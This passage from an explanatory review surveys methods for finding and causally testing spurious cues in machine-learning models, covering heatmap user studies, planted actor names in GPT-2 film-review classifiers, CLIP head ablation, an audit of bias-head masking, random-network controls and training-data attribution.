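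### Can people spot an unknown cue?

A developer who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at images without it. To simulate this, Adebayo and colleagues (2022) compared heatmaps from spurious and normal models on images without the tag. For three of the four methods, the similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42, so the maps differed. But the differences didn't point to a tag, since the images had none. A developer would also usually have no normal model for comparison.

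They also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious cues and told the other group nothing. The median ratings were:

| What participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
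|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The heatmaps helped a little. When participants were not warned, the heatmaps lowered the median rating of the spurious model from 4 to 3 and left the normal model's at 4. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so the typical participant doubted the spurious model without rejecting it.

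Only participants who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the spurious model. The scores come from TCAV, which measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. Someone must therefore already have thought of the cue. The warning alone did not help, since warned participants who saw only predictions still gave the model a 4.

Adebayo and colleagues got somewhat better results in an earlier user study (2020). Participants gave a model with a spurious correlation a median rating of 2 when shown gradient or SmoothGrad heatmaps, and 3 when shown integrated gradients. Some participants still recommended the model, and as a group they rejected it less firmly than models with other faults.

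*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) points out that people mostly relied on the model's predictions to find those other faults. The same paper trained a neural network to detect mislabelled training data in place of a person. The network was right more than 95 percent of the time when it was given the model's predictions, but only 50 to 65 percent when it was given heatmaps. Spurious cues were the exception, perhaps because a model that relies on one still gives correct answers wherever the cue is reliable. Heatmaps are therefore most likely to help with spurious cues, the fault that matters here, though people still found the task hard.

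### Do heatmaps contain information that people miss?

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argue that explanations contain much more information about spurious cues than people can see. They replaced the human viewer with a classifier. For each planted cue, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not, all on pictures of simple shapes. They trained the classifier to tell the two kinds of model apart using explanations from 70 of each, then tested it on explanations from the remaining 60 models. The score is the classifier's accuracy on this test, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

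With integrated gradients on flat shapes, the classifier scored 0.80 for a small square, 0.83 for a stripe and 0.72 for noise across the whole image. On three-dimensional shapes, it scored at least 0.98 for all three cues. It did this well even on pictures from other classes that lacked the cue, where a person would see nothing suspicious in the heatmap.

This result is compatible with the user study because a heatmap can contain information that people can't read from it. Cardozo and colleagues measured whether a trained classifier can recognise differences between heatmaps, while Adebayo's team measured whether people draw the right conclusion from them.

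The results also don't show that the classifier can discover an unknown cue. It learned from the heatmaps of 140 models, with labels showing which models relied on the cue it later had to detect. A developer usually has one model and no such labels. A fairer test of discovery would train the classifier on squares and stripes and then see whether it recognised a model that relied on noise.

Cardozo and colleagues raise a fair objection to the similarity scale in the 2022 study. In their artificial example, perfect heatmaps scored 1.000 for detecting a known cue, and maps of pure noise scored 0.965. If the scale is that insensitive on X-ray and dog images, it may explain some of the narrow gaps in the false-alarm table. The user study doesn't depend on this scale, so the objection doesn't affect its result.

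### Why discovery is harder than confirmation

A developer who suspects a particular cue only has to check that one. They can compute attributions for the label they expect it to favour, and compare the results for inputs that contain the cue and inputs that don't. A developer without a suspicion has to judge every highlighted token. Looking at the five highest-scored tokens in each of 500 reviews means judging 2,500 tokens. A cue that occurs in 1 percent of the reviews would account for about five of those, and the developer would have to notice that it looked wrong without expecting it.

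A single heatmap also describes only one prediction. *ExSum* (2022) points out that people who say a model relies on a watermark mean that it does so in general. To claim this, they need to see the same pattern in many inputs.

One remedy is to let a program look for the pattern. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) describes earlier work that found recurring spurious strategies by grouping similar heatmaps, without specifying them in advance. Its own method divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by attribution, and tests whether the rankings differ between models across a whole dataset. This suits cues that stay in one place, like a hospital tag in a corner. The same word can appear anywhere in a text, so a text version would have to group tokens by identity or meaning instead of position.

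#### Starting from the right evidence

Another approach is to specify what the model should use and look for reliance on anything else. In *Detecting Regional Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers via Token Discarding*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) remove one of an image's 196 tokens at a time and record how much the model's confidence changes. They then draw a box around the object and divide the largest change outside the box by the largest change inside it. This ratio is called the Token Spuriosity Index. If the largest change is 0.10 outside the box and 0.05 inside it, the index is 2.

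High values on ImageNet photographs led the researchers to watermarks that the models were using. Nobody had planted the watermarks, so the method can find real cues without anyone naming them first. The classes with the highest averages included ping-pong balls, pucks and space bars.

Kang and colleagues looked at several hundred high-scoring images and found several reasons for the high scores. Images in some sports classes often included people, and the models focused on them. In other images, the box was in the wrong place, the object was tiny, or two classes were nearly identical. A misplaced box is an annotation error, so a person still has to interpret a high index. The index also doesn't account for the direction of the change, so a background object that distracts the model counts the same as one that helps it.

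They also tried replacing the token removals with the classification token's attention in the last layer, which requires only one run of the model. For correctly classified images, the correlation between the two versions of the index was 0.61 for a model trained with the self-supervised method DINO, but 0.31 for a model trained on labels and 0.29 for a third model. All three had the same architecture, so how well attention could replace measured influence depended on how the model had been trained.

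#### Starting from errors

Several methods look for groups of images on which a model often fails. In *ViG-Bias*, Marani, Hanini and colleagues (2024) added heatmaps to three of these methods. They first checked whether the heatmaps overlapped with a known cue. In a dataset of celebrity photographs, most blond people are women, so a model meant to detect blond hair can use gender instead. They outlined the hair and the face in each image and compared both with the area that Grad-CAM highlighted. In images where gender and hair colour did not follow the usual pattern, the overlap with the face was clearly higher.

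They then ran the three methods on only the highlighted parts of the images and counted how many of the ten top-ranked images in a discovered group belonged to the true group. The share rose by up to 6 percentage points and never fell. For celebrity photographs, one method went from 64 to 70 percent and another from 87 to 90, while the third was already at 100 percent without heatmaps.

The heatmaps thus improved the search, but it mostly worked without them. The main clue came from the model's errors, so the developer needs some data where the cue misleads the model. A highlighted face also doesn't show that the problem is gender rather than age or make-up, for example. Marani and colleagues acknowledge that their approach can't find cues that have no specific location in the image, such as a change in overall brightness caused by a different camera.

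#### Starting from normal behaviour

A developer with some clean data can look for predictions that depart from the model's usual attribution pattern. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) does this for models that combine images and text. In one test, a marker planted in the image raised the average share of attribution on the image from 39.6 to 74.9 percent. Detecting this rise required knowing the model's usual share, but not what the marker looked like.

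At a strict threshold, the method flagged every prediction with a planted image cue and 73.8 percent of those with a planted text cue, with no false alarms. At a looser threshold, it caught 81.0 percent of the text cues but also flagged 4.4 percent of clean inputs in one dataset and 6.7 percent in the other.

When a cue is rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs contain a cue, and a method detects 81 percent of them with a false-alarm rate of 4.4 percent. It would flag 81 inputs with the cue and about 436 without it, so about five out of six alarms would be false.

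### Has anyone tested attention flow this way?

None of these planted-cue tests included attention flow. Zhou and colleagues tested a single attention layer in a recurrent network, and Kang and colleagues compared last-layer attention with token removal on natural images. Bastings and colleagues left attention out, citing earlier evidence that it had little predictive power. Some newer tests use related ideas. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) scores words in text classifiers by combining attention weights with each head's effect on the output, and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) traces a planted patch back to the training images.

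One reason for the gap is that attention flow is slow to compute. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) left it out of its experiments for this reason, and *AtMan* (2023) describes it as impractical for large language models. At the 73 seconds per prompt that Jin and colleagues measured, 1,000 heatmaps would take about 20 hours. This is a serious obstacle to discovering unsuspected biases, which depends on looking at many inputs.

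That obstacle is much smaller for a planted-cue test on short texts with a model like BERT. A researcher could plant Bastings's tokens in a sentiment dataset and count how often they have the highest flow. The researcher could then train a second model on data where the same tokens appear at random, and count how often flow highlights them even though they don't predict the label. Attention flow might well do badly on this second part, since it doesn't measure a token's effect on the output.

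## How can a suspected cause be tested?

To find out whether a cue affects a model's predictions, a developer has to change the cue and see whether the predictions change. Metzger and colleagues made one such edit when they added a smiling emoji to a sentence about a killer. But one edit to one sentence leaves many other explanations open, and so would switching off one attention head. A thorough test has seven checks:

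1. Make the same counterfactual edit to many inputs, changing one feature and leaving the rest alone. This rules out a quirk of one sentence.
2. Make control edits with neutral tokens. This rules out the possibility that any edit of that kind would have the same effect.
3. Switch off the component that seems to carry the cue's influence, or replace its activity with activity from another input. This rules out a component that attends to the cue without affecting the output.
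4. Do the same to many random sets of comparable components. This rules out an effect that almost any components would produce.
5. Run a positive control, which is a case where the procedure ought to find an effect. This rules out a procedure that is too weak to find anything.
6. Check that the model's output is still well formed. This rules out an improvement that is really damage.
7. Vary the cue separately from whatever usually accompanies it. This rules out a companion of the cue as the real cause.

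Repairing only the dataset may not require intervening on the model's components, because editing the input can show that the model relies on the cue. Intervening on components matters when someone attributes an error to a particular head, as Metzger and colleagues did with the mistranslated pilot, or wants to repair the model directly.

### Swapping actors' names in 10,000 reviews

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, researchers planted actors' names in film reviews and fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify the reviews as positive or negative. One actor's name appeared only in positive training reviews and another's only in negative ones. The planted names were in about 0.3 percent of the 24,862 training reviews.

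The researchers then took about 10,000 test reviews and swapped the actor's name in each, leaving the rest of the text alone. They called the dataset ActorCorr. The table gives the percentage of reviews classified correctly, averaged over four models with different pairs of names:

| Test reviews | Original name | Name from positive training reviews | Name from negative training reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
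| Positive | 84.1 | 96.8 | 54.3 |
| Negative | 69.9 | 33.4 | 87.4 |

The misleading name lowered accuracy by 30 points on positive reviews and 36 points on negative ones. When the researchers planted the names in 1 percent of the training reviews, the models misclassified almost every review that contained a misleading name.

At 0.1 percent, putting Morgan Freeman's name in negative reviews lowered accuracy by 16 points and Cate Blanchett's by 15, but Meryl Streep's and Tom Hanks's by less than 1. A developer who tested only Tom Hanks's name would have wrongly concluded that such a rare cue was harmless. Each name had its own separately trained model, so the differences could come from chance in training. They could also come from what GPT-2 had already learned about the actors. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which uses the same design with a different model, warns that actors'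 names may carry associations from pretraining. It also reports results for the two classes separately, because a cue can affect one class more than the other.

Any change of name might have confused the model, so the researchers also inserted random names with the same gender and number of tokens as the planted one. In one model, random names left accuracy on positive reviews at 83.1 percent, about the same as with the original names. The name planted in negative reviews lowered that accuracy to 63.5 percent, which shows that the model reacted to that particular name.

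### Finding the heads that use the cue

To find out how the names affected the prediction, the researchers used path patching, a form of activation patching that also shows which route an effect takes. For each component, such as an attention head, they did the following:

1. Run the model on a review with the planted name.
2. Run it on the same review with a random name, and store the component's activity.
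3. Run it on the planted name again, but replace the component's activity with the stored version.

They measured the change in the logit difference, the gap between the model's raw scores for the two labels. This gap equals the log of the ratio of the labels' probabilities. The random name had to have the same number of tokens so that every position in one run had a counterpart in the other.

In 200 positive reviews with the misleading name, one head in layer 11 had the largest direct effect, followed by two heads in layer 10. The researchers found that these heads depended mainly on feed-forward networks, especially the one in the first layer. They interpret this to mean that the feed-forward networks retrieve information about the actor, and the late heads then carry it to the position where the model gives its answer. Attention flow would leave out the retrieval step.

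Attention was still a useful clue in this model, because the most important head attended more to the planted name than to random names. But in models trained with fewer planted names, the influence was spread over more components, and the most important head's attention no longer differed between planted and random names. Looking at attention may therefore work worst for rare cues, which developers are also most likely to overlook.

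The researchers also tested whether the components they had found were enough to produce the effect. They ran the model on reviews with a random name, but replaced these components' activity with their activity from the run with the misleading name. Accuracy on positive reviews fell by 11.0 points, which was 57 percent of the 19.5-point fall that the misleading name caused. On negative reviews, where the same name raised accuracy, the components reproduced 69 percent of the rise. The rest of the name's influence must have come through other parts of the model.

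Switching off the heads reduced the average drop in accuracy caused by misleading names from 30 points to 6. Accuracy with the original names changed by less than a point, so the ablation did little general damage. Accuracy on positive reviews recovered almost completely, but negative reviews with a misleading name were still classified 11 points less accurately than those with the original name. The researchers don't report switching off random heads for comparison.

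Ablation can also miss a component that matters. Suppose two heads each detect a cue, and the model predicts "positive" if either of them does. Switching off one head doesn't change the prediction because the other is enough. Patching can reveal the head's role, because copying its activity from an input with the cue into a run on an input without the cue makes the model predict "positive". *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) works through an abstract version of this example and points out that in a large network, researchers usually don't know in advance which interventions would separate such routes to a prediction.

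### Comparing with random heads

CLIP is a model that matches images with text, so it can classify a photograph by comparing it with descriptions such as "a photo of a waterbird". In *Debiasing CLIP*, Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025) tried to correct the model's reliance on backgrounds using Waterbirds, a set of images in which land birds and water birds appear against land or water.

They looked at images with misleading backgrounds, such as a water bird on land, and compared the heads' contributions when CLIP was wrong with their contributions when it was right. If a head mattered more in the wrong predictions, they treated it as spurious. If it mattered more in the right ones, they treated it as a bird head. They then made two changes:

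- **Ablation.** They replaced each spurious head's output with its average over the dataset, so that it no longer varied between images.
- **Strengthening.** In the bird heads, they amplified features that distinguish the two kinds of bird, using descriptions written by GPT-4o.

The worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of bird and background that CLIP handles worst, was as follows (in percent):

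| Version | Smallest model | Middle model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 49.7 | 44.5 | 50.3 |
| Ablation only | 62.5 | 51.8 | 60.5 |
| Strengthening only | 67.3 | 72.9 | 69.7 |
| Both | 73.3 | 74.6 | 71.3 |
| Both, on random heads | 36.9 | 15.2 | 43.1 |

Ablation alone raised accuracy by 7 to 13 points, and strengthening alone raised it more. Applying both to random heads lowered accuracy, so the choice of heads mattered.

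The results for gender bias are harder to interpret. Yeo and colleagues used artificial images of men and women in different occupations and measured how much CLIP's accuracy differed between the sexes. For the ten occupations with the largest gaps, the average gap in points was:

| Version | Smallest model | Middle model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.0 | 54.7 | 67.7 |
| Ablation only | 43.9 | 43.7 | 59.5 |
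| Both | 10.0 | 18.0 | 27.4 |
| Both, on random heads | 30.5 | 35.3 | 33.4 |

Making both changes to random heads reduced the gap more than only ablating the chosen ones did. This doesn't prove that the chosen heads were wrong, because the random heads also received the strengthening. A fair control for ablation alone would be to ablate random heads and do nothing else, but Yeo and colleagues don't report that. They also give only one figure per model for random heads, without a range.

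To examine what the spurious heads were doing, the researchers had CLIP classify the background instead of the bird. Ablating these heads harmed performance on this task much less than ablating another set of heads. They concluded that the spurious heads link the background to a kind of bird, while other heads recognise the background itself. Without this test, a researcher might have assumed that the spurious heads simply detect backgrounds.

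### An audit of "bias heads"

*Debiasing LLMs by Masking Unfairness-Driving Attention Heads* (2025) presents DiffHeads, a method that finds attention heads that seem to cause unfair answers and switches them off. Alam (2026), in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, tested this approach on the same two chat models, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

Alam asked the models to choose between two social groups, for example whether men or women are more trustworthy, and used a role-play instruction to encourage them to choose. Alam counted an answer as unfair if it picked a group and fair if it declined or hedged. Alam then scored each attention head by how strongly its output pointed in a reference direction derived from the answer, averaged the scores separately over fair and unfair answers, and selected the heads that ranked in the top 20 for unfair answers but not for fair ones.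 This gave ten heads in each model.

Qwen and Llama both showed the behaviour that DiffHeads tries to explain. When they answered directly, 80.0 percent of Qwen's classifiable answers and 77.8 percent of Llama's were unfair, compared with 22.5 and 16.7 percent when they reasoned step by step first. These rates alone don't show whether the selected heads contributed to the difference.

#### Was it just the length of the answers?

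Picking a group usually takes fewer words than declining, so the scores might have reflected length instead of unfairness. To check, Alam used the same scores to build a second map of the heads, comparing long answers with short ones regardless of fairness. The two maps had a correlation of −0.950 in Qwen and −0.768 in Llama, so heads that scored high for unfair answers mostly scored low for long ones. Of the ten top-ranked heads, nine in Qwen and eight in Llama were among the ten with the lowest length scores.

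Further checks supported this explanation. The correlation remained strong when Alam scored only the first 12 tokens of each answer, used a milder role-play instruction or looked only at direct answers. But unfair answers were still mostly short and fair answers mostly long in all of these data, so the checks could show that the scores were related to length, but not that length was the reason.

Alam then broke the link between length and fairness. Two new prompts asked the model either to state its choice and explain it in detail, or to answer in one short sentence. These produced the missing combinations, long unfair answers and short fair ones. Alam kept the ten heads and the 60 questions the same, and could classify 220 of the 240 answers. Within each prompt, the heads' score had these correlations:

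| Prompt | With answer length | With the unfair label |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | −0.679 | +0.780 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +0.224 | +0.615 |
| Detailed explanation | −0.277 | +0.387 |
| One short sentence | −0.025 | +0.725 |

Across all four prompts combined, the correlation with length was −0.758, which again seemed to confirm the explanation. But among the one-sentence answers, length explained only 1 percent of the variance in the score. That figure is weaker evidence against the explanation than it looks, because those answers averaged 10 tokens and couldn't vary much in length.

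The comparison between prompts is more convincing. The scores were relatively high for the one-sentence answers, low for the detailed explanations, which averaged about 165 tokens, and relatively high again for the step-by-step answers, which averaged about 384. If the heads responded only to length, the scores would have risen or fallen steadily as the answers got longer.

The choice of prompt explained 64 percent of the variance in the score across prompts, more than length (43 percent) or the unfair label (27 percent). The prompts differed in wording, format and the answers they produced, so Alam can't say what about them mattered.

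Before the experiment, Alam predicted that the heads would track length and that their relationship with the unfair label would largely disappear. The second prediction was wrong. Several correlational checks had agreed, but they all relied on data with the same flaw, so their agreement added little evidence. A developer who compares several attribution methods on one biased dataset could be misled in the same way.

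Rejecting length as the explanation doesn't show that the heads represent unfairness, because the score could have reflected only whether an answer named a group. Among the one-sentence answers, the unfair label matched the presence of a group's name in 59 of 60 cases. The labeling partly explains this match, because an answer could count as unfair only if it named a group, while short refusals tended to say things like "not determined by gender". Separating the two explanations would require many fair answers that name the groups, such as "Neither men nor women are more trustworthy". Alam suggests other designs, such as comparing the probabilities the model gives to a fixed set of answers.

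#### Did switching off the heads help?

Alam tested the heads on 80 new questions. The original description of DiffHeads left part of the calculation open, so Alam selected heads under two readings of it. The table gives the share of classifiable answers that were unfair:

| Model | No heads off | Selected heads off, two readings | Random heads off, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.762 | 0.775 and 0.873 | 0.641 to 1.000 |
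| Llama | 0.708 | 0.795 and 0.582 | 0.603 to 0.886 |

Alam excluded the only result that looks like an improvement, a reduction of 0.127 to 0.582, because the ablation had damaged the model's output. Alam could not classify 25 of the 80 answers in that test, and 32 of the remaining 55 were unfair. Counting the unclassifiable answers as "not unfair" would have lowered the share of unfair answers to 32 out of 80, or 0.40, and made the ablation look even more successful.

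Garbled answers can also be counted as fair. The models sometimes repeated words, as in "People from the the north", and a labelling rule can misclassify such text as an answer that declines to choose. In an earlier test with 100 questions, switching off one random set of heads stopped 19 answers from counting as unfair, but 14 of those were garbled.

Comparing the selected heads with a single random set isn't enough to tell whether they are special, because results can vary widely between random sets. Alam drew ten sets for each model, replacing each selected head with another from the same layer, and excluded one set for Qwen and two for Llama because they broke too many answers. In Qwen, the remaining sets changed the unfair share by between −0.12 and +0.24.

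An ablation can also appear to have no effect because it wasn't active when the model produced its answers. In one of Alam's early runs, the code that switched off the heads had detached without an error message. In a later run, the function that checked the ablation turned it off again before the model answered. Alam discarded both runs and from then on interpreted a result only after confirming that the model's probabilities and text had changed.

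As a positive control, Alam used the same scores to choose a different set of heads, which reliably changed the answers in both models. The procedure could therefore detect an effect of that kind, which makes the lack of improvement from the original set more informative.

The audit has important limits. Alam used 60 questions to select the heads, compared with 2,516 in the original work, and the method might select better heads with more data. Alam also quantised both models, storing their weights with less precision (4 bits each) to save memory. A set of rules labelled the answers, and it agreed with Alam's own judgement on 87 percent of a sample of 120. The results show that neither a plausible map of heads nor a lower unfairness score is enough to establish that a method has found the heads that carry bias. They don't show that the models are unbiased, or that no heads carry bias.

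### Would an untrained network give the same result?

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it made very many comparisons without correcting for chance. Méloux and colleagues use the term "dead salmon" for a similar failure in AI research, where a method finds an explanation in a system that contains nothing to explain.

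Their remedy is to apply the same method to networks with the same architecture but random weights. If B random networks are tested and k of them score at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

For example, if 3 of 100 random networks do as well as the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 can be enough for a basic test.

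Méloux and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict the sentiment of film reviews from the vectors inside BERT. The classifiers did clearly better than guessing in every layer, but the researchers could not statistically distinguish any layer from 100 randomly initialised versions of BERT. Words carry information about sentiment, and some of it survives processing by random layers. Predicting sentiment from a layer therefore doesn't show that the layer learned anything about sentiment in training.

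*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes how *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) tested attribution methods by comparing heatmaps from properly trained models with heatmaps from models that had random weights or were trained on random labels. Only two of the methods fully passed. For a picture of a handwritten zero, many methods produced sensible-looking heatmaps even when the model had learned from random labels and could do no better than guess.

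Comparing the attention flow of trained and untrained models could be very informative. An untrained encoder usually spreads its attention almost evenly, so every token might have a single-head flow close to the 1.0 that Metzger and colleagues found for the emoji. An untrained decoder would probably show a first-token pattern too.

Comparison with a random network is a weak test, however, because a trained model can pass it and still use the cue differently from how a researcher thinks. Méloux and colleagues recommend choosing the comparison to fit the question, for example by randomising only some layers, shuffling the labels or using a partly trained model. A copy of RoBERTa fine-tuned on shuffled labels would be more useful than one with random weights for finding out whether the tweet labels taught the model to use emojis.

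### A test for the emoji

The emoji hypothesis has two parts, which need separate tests. The first is that a smiling emoji pushes the classifier towards "positive", and the second is that the heads with high flow from the emoji carry this influence.

#### Does the emoji change the label?

A developer could take 500 tweets that the model wasn't trained on, with a mixture of negative, neutral and positive ones, and remove any emojis. They could then give each tweet six different endings:

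| Ending | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Full stop | The starting point |
| No full stop | Whether the missing full stop matters |
| Full stop and smiling emoji | The effect of adding only the emoji |
| Smiling emoji, no full stop | The edit that Metzger and colleagues made |
| Full stop and chair emoji | Whether any emoji has the same effect |
| Full stop and angry emoji | Whether the emotion matters |

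The logit difference between "positive" and "negative" is a better measure than the change in probability, because probabilities change little near 0 and 1. In the published example, adding "good" raised the logit difference by about 1.0, and replacing the full stop with the emoji raised it by about 6.5. The first four endings would show how much of the 6.5 increase came from the emoji. If the chair emoji had nearly the same effect as the smiling one, the model would be reacting to emojis in general.

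The developer should also move the emoji to the start of the tweet to check whether its effect depends on coming last. They should report results separately for negative, neutral and positive tweets, since an average could hide an effect that appears in only one group.

#### Do the high-flow heads carry the effect?

Each of RoBERTa's 12 single-head networks uses the heads with the same number in all 12 layers, so each candidate is a set of 12 heads. The developer could use half of the tweets to pick the set with the most flow from the emoji and the other half for the test, so that heads aren't chosen and tested on the same examples.

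They would then run the model on a tweet with the smiling emoji, but replace the chosen heads' activity with their activity on the same tweet with the chair emoji. If the heads carry the emoji's influence, the logit difference should move towards its value for the chair emoji. Both emojis must take up the same number of tokens so that the positions match.

The chosen set also needs to reduce the emoji's effect more than other sets of heads do. There are only 11 other sets with matching head numbers, so the chosen set would have a 1 in 12 chance of ranking first at random. A better test would draw 100 random sets, each with one head from every layer. If two of them reduced the emoji's effect at least as much as the chosen set, the p-value would be 3/101, or about 0.03.

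Replacing the activity of all 144 heads at every position should completely remove the difference between the two emojis, because information about the emoji can reach the classification token only through attention. If some of the difference remains, the code has a mistake. This checks that the patching works, but the developer also needs a positive control to show that the test can detect the influence of a small set of heads. They could replace "love" with "hate" in other tweets, use patching to find heads that carry the difference, and check that the test detects those heads in new tweets. If it doesn't, failing to find heads for the emoji would be little evidence that there are none.

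Patching or ablation can damage a classifier, even though the damage won't show up as garbled sentences. If the classifier began labelling every tweet "neutral", the emoji would no longer affect its output, but the classifier would be useless. The developer should therefore make the same intervention on tweets without emojis and check that accuracy hasn't fallen.

Even if the emoji and the chosen heads pass every check, the model's reliance on the emoji may not be a fault. To find out, the developer could ask people to label the edited tweets too. If most people also change their answer to "positive" when they see the emoji, the model is using it much as they do, and there may be no bias to remove.

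## How is a bias traced to the training data?

A classifier could have learned to rely on smiling emojis from at least three sources. The tweets in the fine-tuning set might mostly pair the emoji with positive messages. Annotators might have labelled tweets positive because of the emoji, regardless of the words. Or the model might have learned in pretraining that the emoji appears in the same contexts as happy words. The edits that prove reliance would give the same result in all three cases, but each case needs a different repair. A developer would need to collect different tweets in the first, relabel the existing ones in the second, and counteract the association learned in pretraining in the third.

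### Counting the cue and the label

The quickest check is to count how often the cue and the label occur together. Suppose 200 training tweets contain a smiling emoji and 180 of these are positive, while 40 percent of all the tweets are positive. The share of emoji tweets that are positive is 180/200 = 0.9. Dividing this by 0.4 gives a lift of 2.25, so a tweet with the emoji is 2.25 times as likely to be positive as a random tweet. The pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of the lift, log₂ 2.25, or about 1.17 bits. It is 0 when the cue and the label are unrelated.

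PMI overrates rare words. A word that occurs in only two tweets, both positive, has a PMI of 1.32 bits, higher than the emoji's 1.17, even though two random tweets would both be positive 16 percent of the time. Local mutual information corrects for this by multiplying the PMI by the share of all items that have both the cue and the label. In a dataset of 10,000 tweets, the emoji would score 0.018 × 1.17 = 0.021 and the rare word only 0.0003.

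The counts can't separate biased sampling from biased labelling. To tell them apart, a developer could ask people to relabel the 200 tweets with the emojis hidden. If they still label about 180 positive, the words alone justify the labels. If they label only 120 positive, about 60 of the original labels may have depended on the emoji.

A strong correlation also doesn't prove that the model uses the cue. If nearly every positive tweet with an emoji also contains a word like "love", the model can predict the label from the word and learn little about the emoji. "Love" would have a high PMI too, so a ranking by PMI mixes spurious cues with real evidence. In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) add that counts of single words can't reveal more abstract patterns, such as how many words two sentences share.

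### Weighting the counts by attention

Ren and Xiong (2023), in *HuaSLIM*, tried to separate spurious cues from real evidence by combining label counts with attention. Their detection step works as follows:

1. In each training text, record how much attention the classification token gives each word in the last layer.
2. Compute local mutual information for each word and label, but add up attention weights instead of counting occurrences.
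3. Do the same with simulated human attention, using a model of reading that estimates how long people look at each word.
4. Rescale both lists to run from 0 to 1. If a word's score is n in the model's list and h in the human list, its shortcut score is (n − h)/n.

The shortcut score is meant to be high for words that attract the model's attention but not a reader's. A word with n = 0.8 and h = 0.2 scores 0.75, while one with n = 0.8 and h = 0.7 scores about 0.13. One flaw in the formula is that rescaling gives the lowest-scoring word in the human list an h of 0, so its shortcut score is 1 even if the model barely attends to it. Reading time is also only a rough guide to relevance, since people may linger on a word because it is unusual.

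To test the detection step, Ren and Xiong masked the 5 percent of tokens with the highest shortcut scores in the training data and retrained BERT. Accuracy rose from 23.2 to 40.7 percent on pairs of questions that share most of their words but mean different things, though masking words chosen by label counts alone raised it to 35.7. In a fact-checking test, accuracy rose from 63.1 to 67.5 percent with the full method but only to 64.1 with label counts alone, so most of this smaller gain came from adding attention. The comparison doesn't include masking random words, so some of the improvement could come from masking itself.

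This test is closer to the 2022 claim than anything Metzger and colleagues reported, because it used attention scores to help decide which training data to change. But the scores came only from the last layer, where information from different words has already mixed, and nobody has repeated the test with attention flow.

### Ranking training examples by influence

Training-data attribution looks for the training examples that contributed to a particular output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) distinguishes methods that search for near-exact copies of the output from methods that use gradients to estimate each example's effect. A bias rarely appears as copied text, so the gradient methods are more useful for tracing it.

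The best-known are influence functions, which estimate how a behaviour φ would change if one training example counted slightly more:

influence = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L

∇L is the gradient of the model's loss on the training example, where the loss measures how wrong the model is. Training moves the parameters against this gradient. H describes how the loss curves around the trained parameters, and its inverse is used to estimate how much the example changes those parameters. ∇φ measures how the behaviour changes with the parameters. With two parameters and no correction for curvature, a loss gradient of (−3, 1) and a behaviour gradient of (2, 0) give an influence of 6, so more weight on this example would strengthen the behaviour.

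Calculating H exactly is impractical for a large model, so researchers approximate it. A simpler alternative is to drop the formula and rank training examples by how close their vectors in the model are to the test input's vector.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, report that influence scores tend to favour training examples that look like the test input. They cite work in which a plain keyword search matched or beat influence-based methods at finding the training text behind a fact. In their own example, a model gave violent advice about revenge and also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. The training examples with the highest influence scores for this answer were largely about legal terms, tax relief and cooking, so a developer reading them would learn little about the violence.

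### Highlighting words in the training examples

Even when the ranking is right, a developer has to work out what the top examples have in common. Pezeshkpour and colleagues therefore combined the two kinds of attribution. Their method first finds influential training examples and then highlights the words that made them influential. For instance, if a model calls the tweet "yo! that's sick" toxic, the method might retrieve the training tweet "shut up!" and highlight the exclamation mark.

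They tested this on two known cues. Some film reviews contain a rating such as "8/10", and inverting these ratings flipped 34 percent of a BERT classifier's predictions, so the model was using them. The other cue was word overlap, which leads models to assume that one sentence follows from another if they share most of their words. The table shows how often each combination highlighted the cue, in percent:

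| Ranking of examples + highlighting of words | Film ratings | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.7 | 16.7 |
| Similarity + gradients | 84.0 | 71.6 |
| Similarity + integrated gradients | 53.0 | 80.9 |
| Influence + gradients | 98.0 | 37.9 |
| Influence + integrated gradients | 78.0 | 39.5 |

Influence with gradients was the best of these four for ratings and the worst for overlap, so a developer who doesn't know the cue can't tell which combination to trust. For ratings, integrated gradients on the test reviews reached 78 percent without any search of the training data. The test inputs had been chosen because they contained the cue. Pezeshkpour and colleagues call the need for a good validation set the biggest caveat to their approach.

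The method also found cues the researchers hadn't known about. Reading the influential tweets in a hate-speech dataset revealed nothing obvious, but the highlighted words included "@", "!" and "is". Masking these tokens flipped 10.5, 7.6 and 12.5 percent of predictions, compared with 1.8 percent for random tokens.

A second discovery concerned questions of the form "Is X the same as Y?" When a model answered one, the most influential training questions often had the same form. Counting how often cues appear with each label would not have revealed this, because the form wasn't associated with either answer. Changing the wording to "Is X different from Y?" should have reversed every answer, but it reversed only 23 percent of them.

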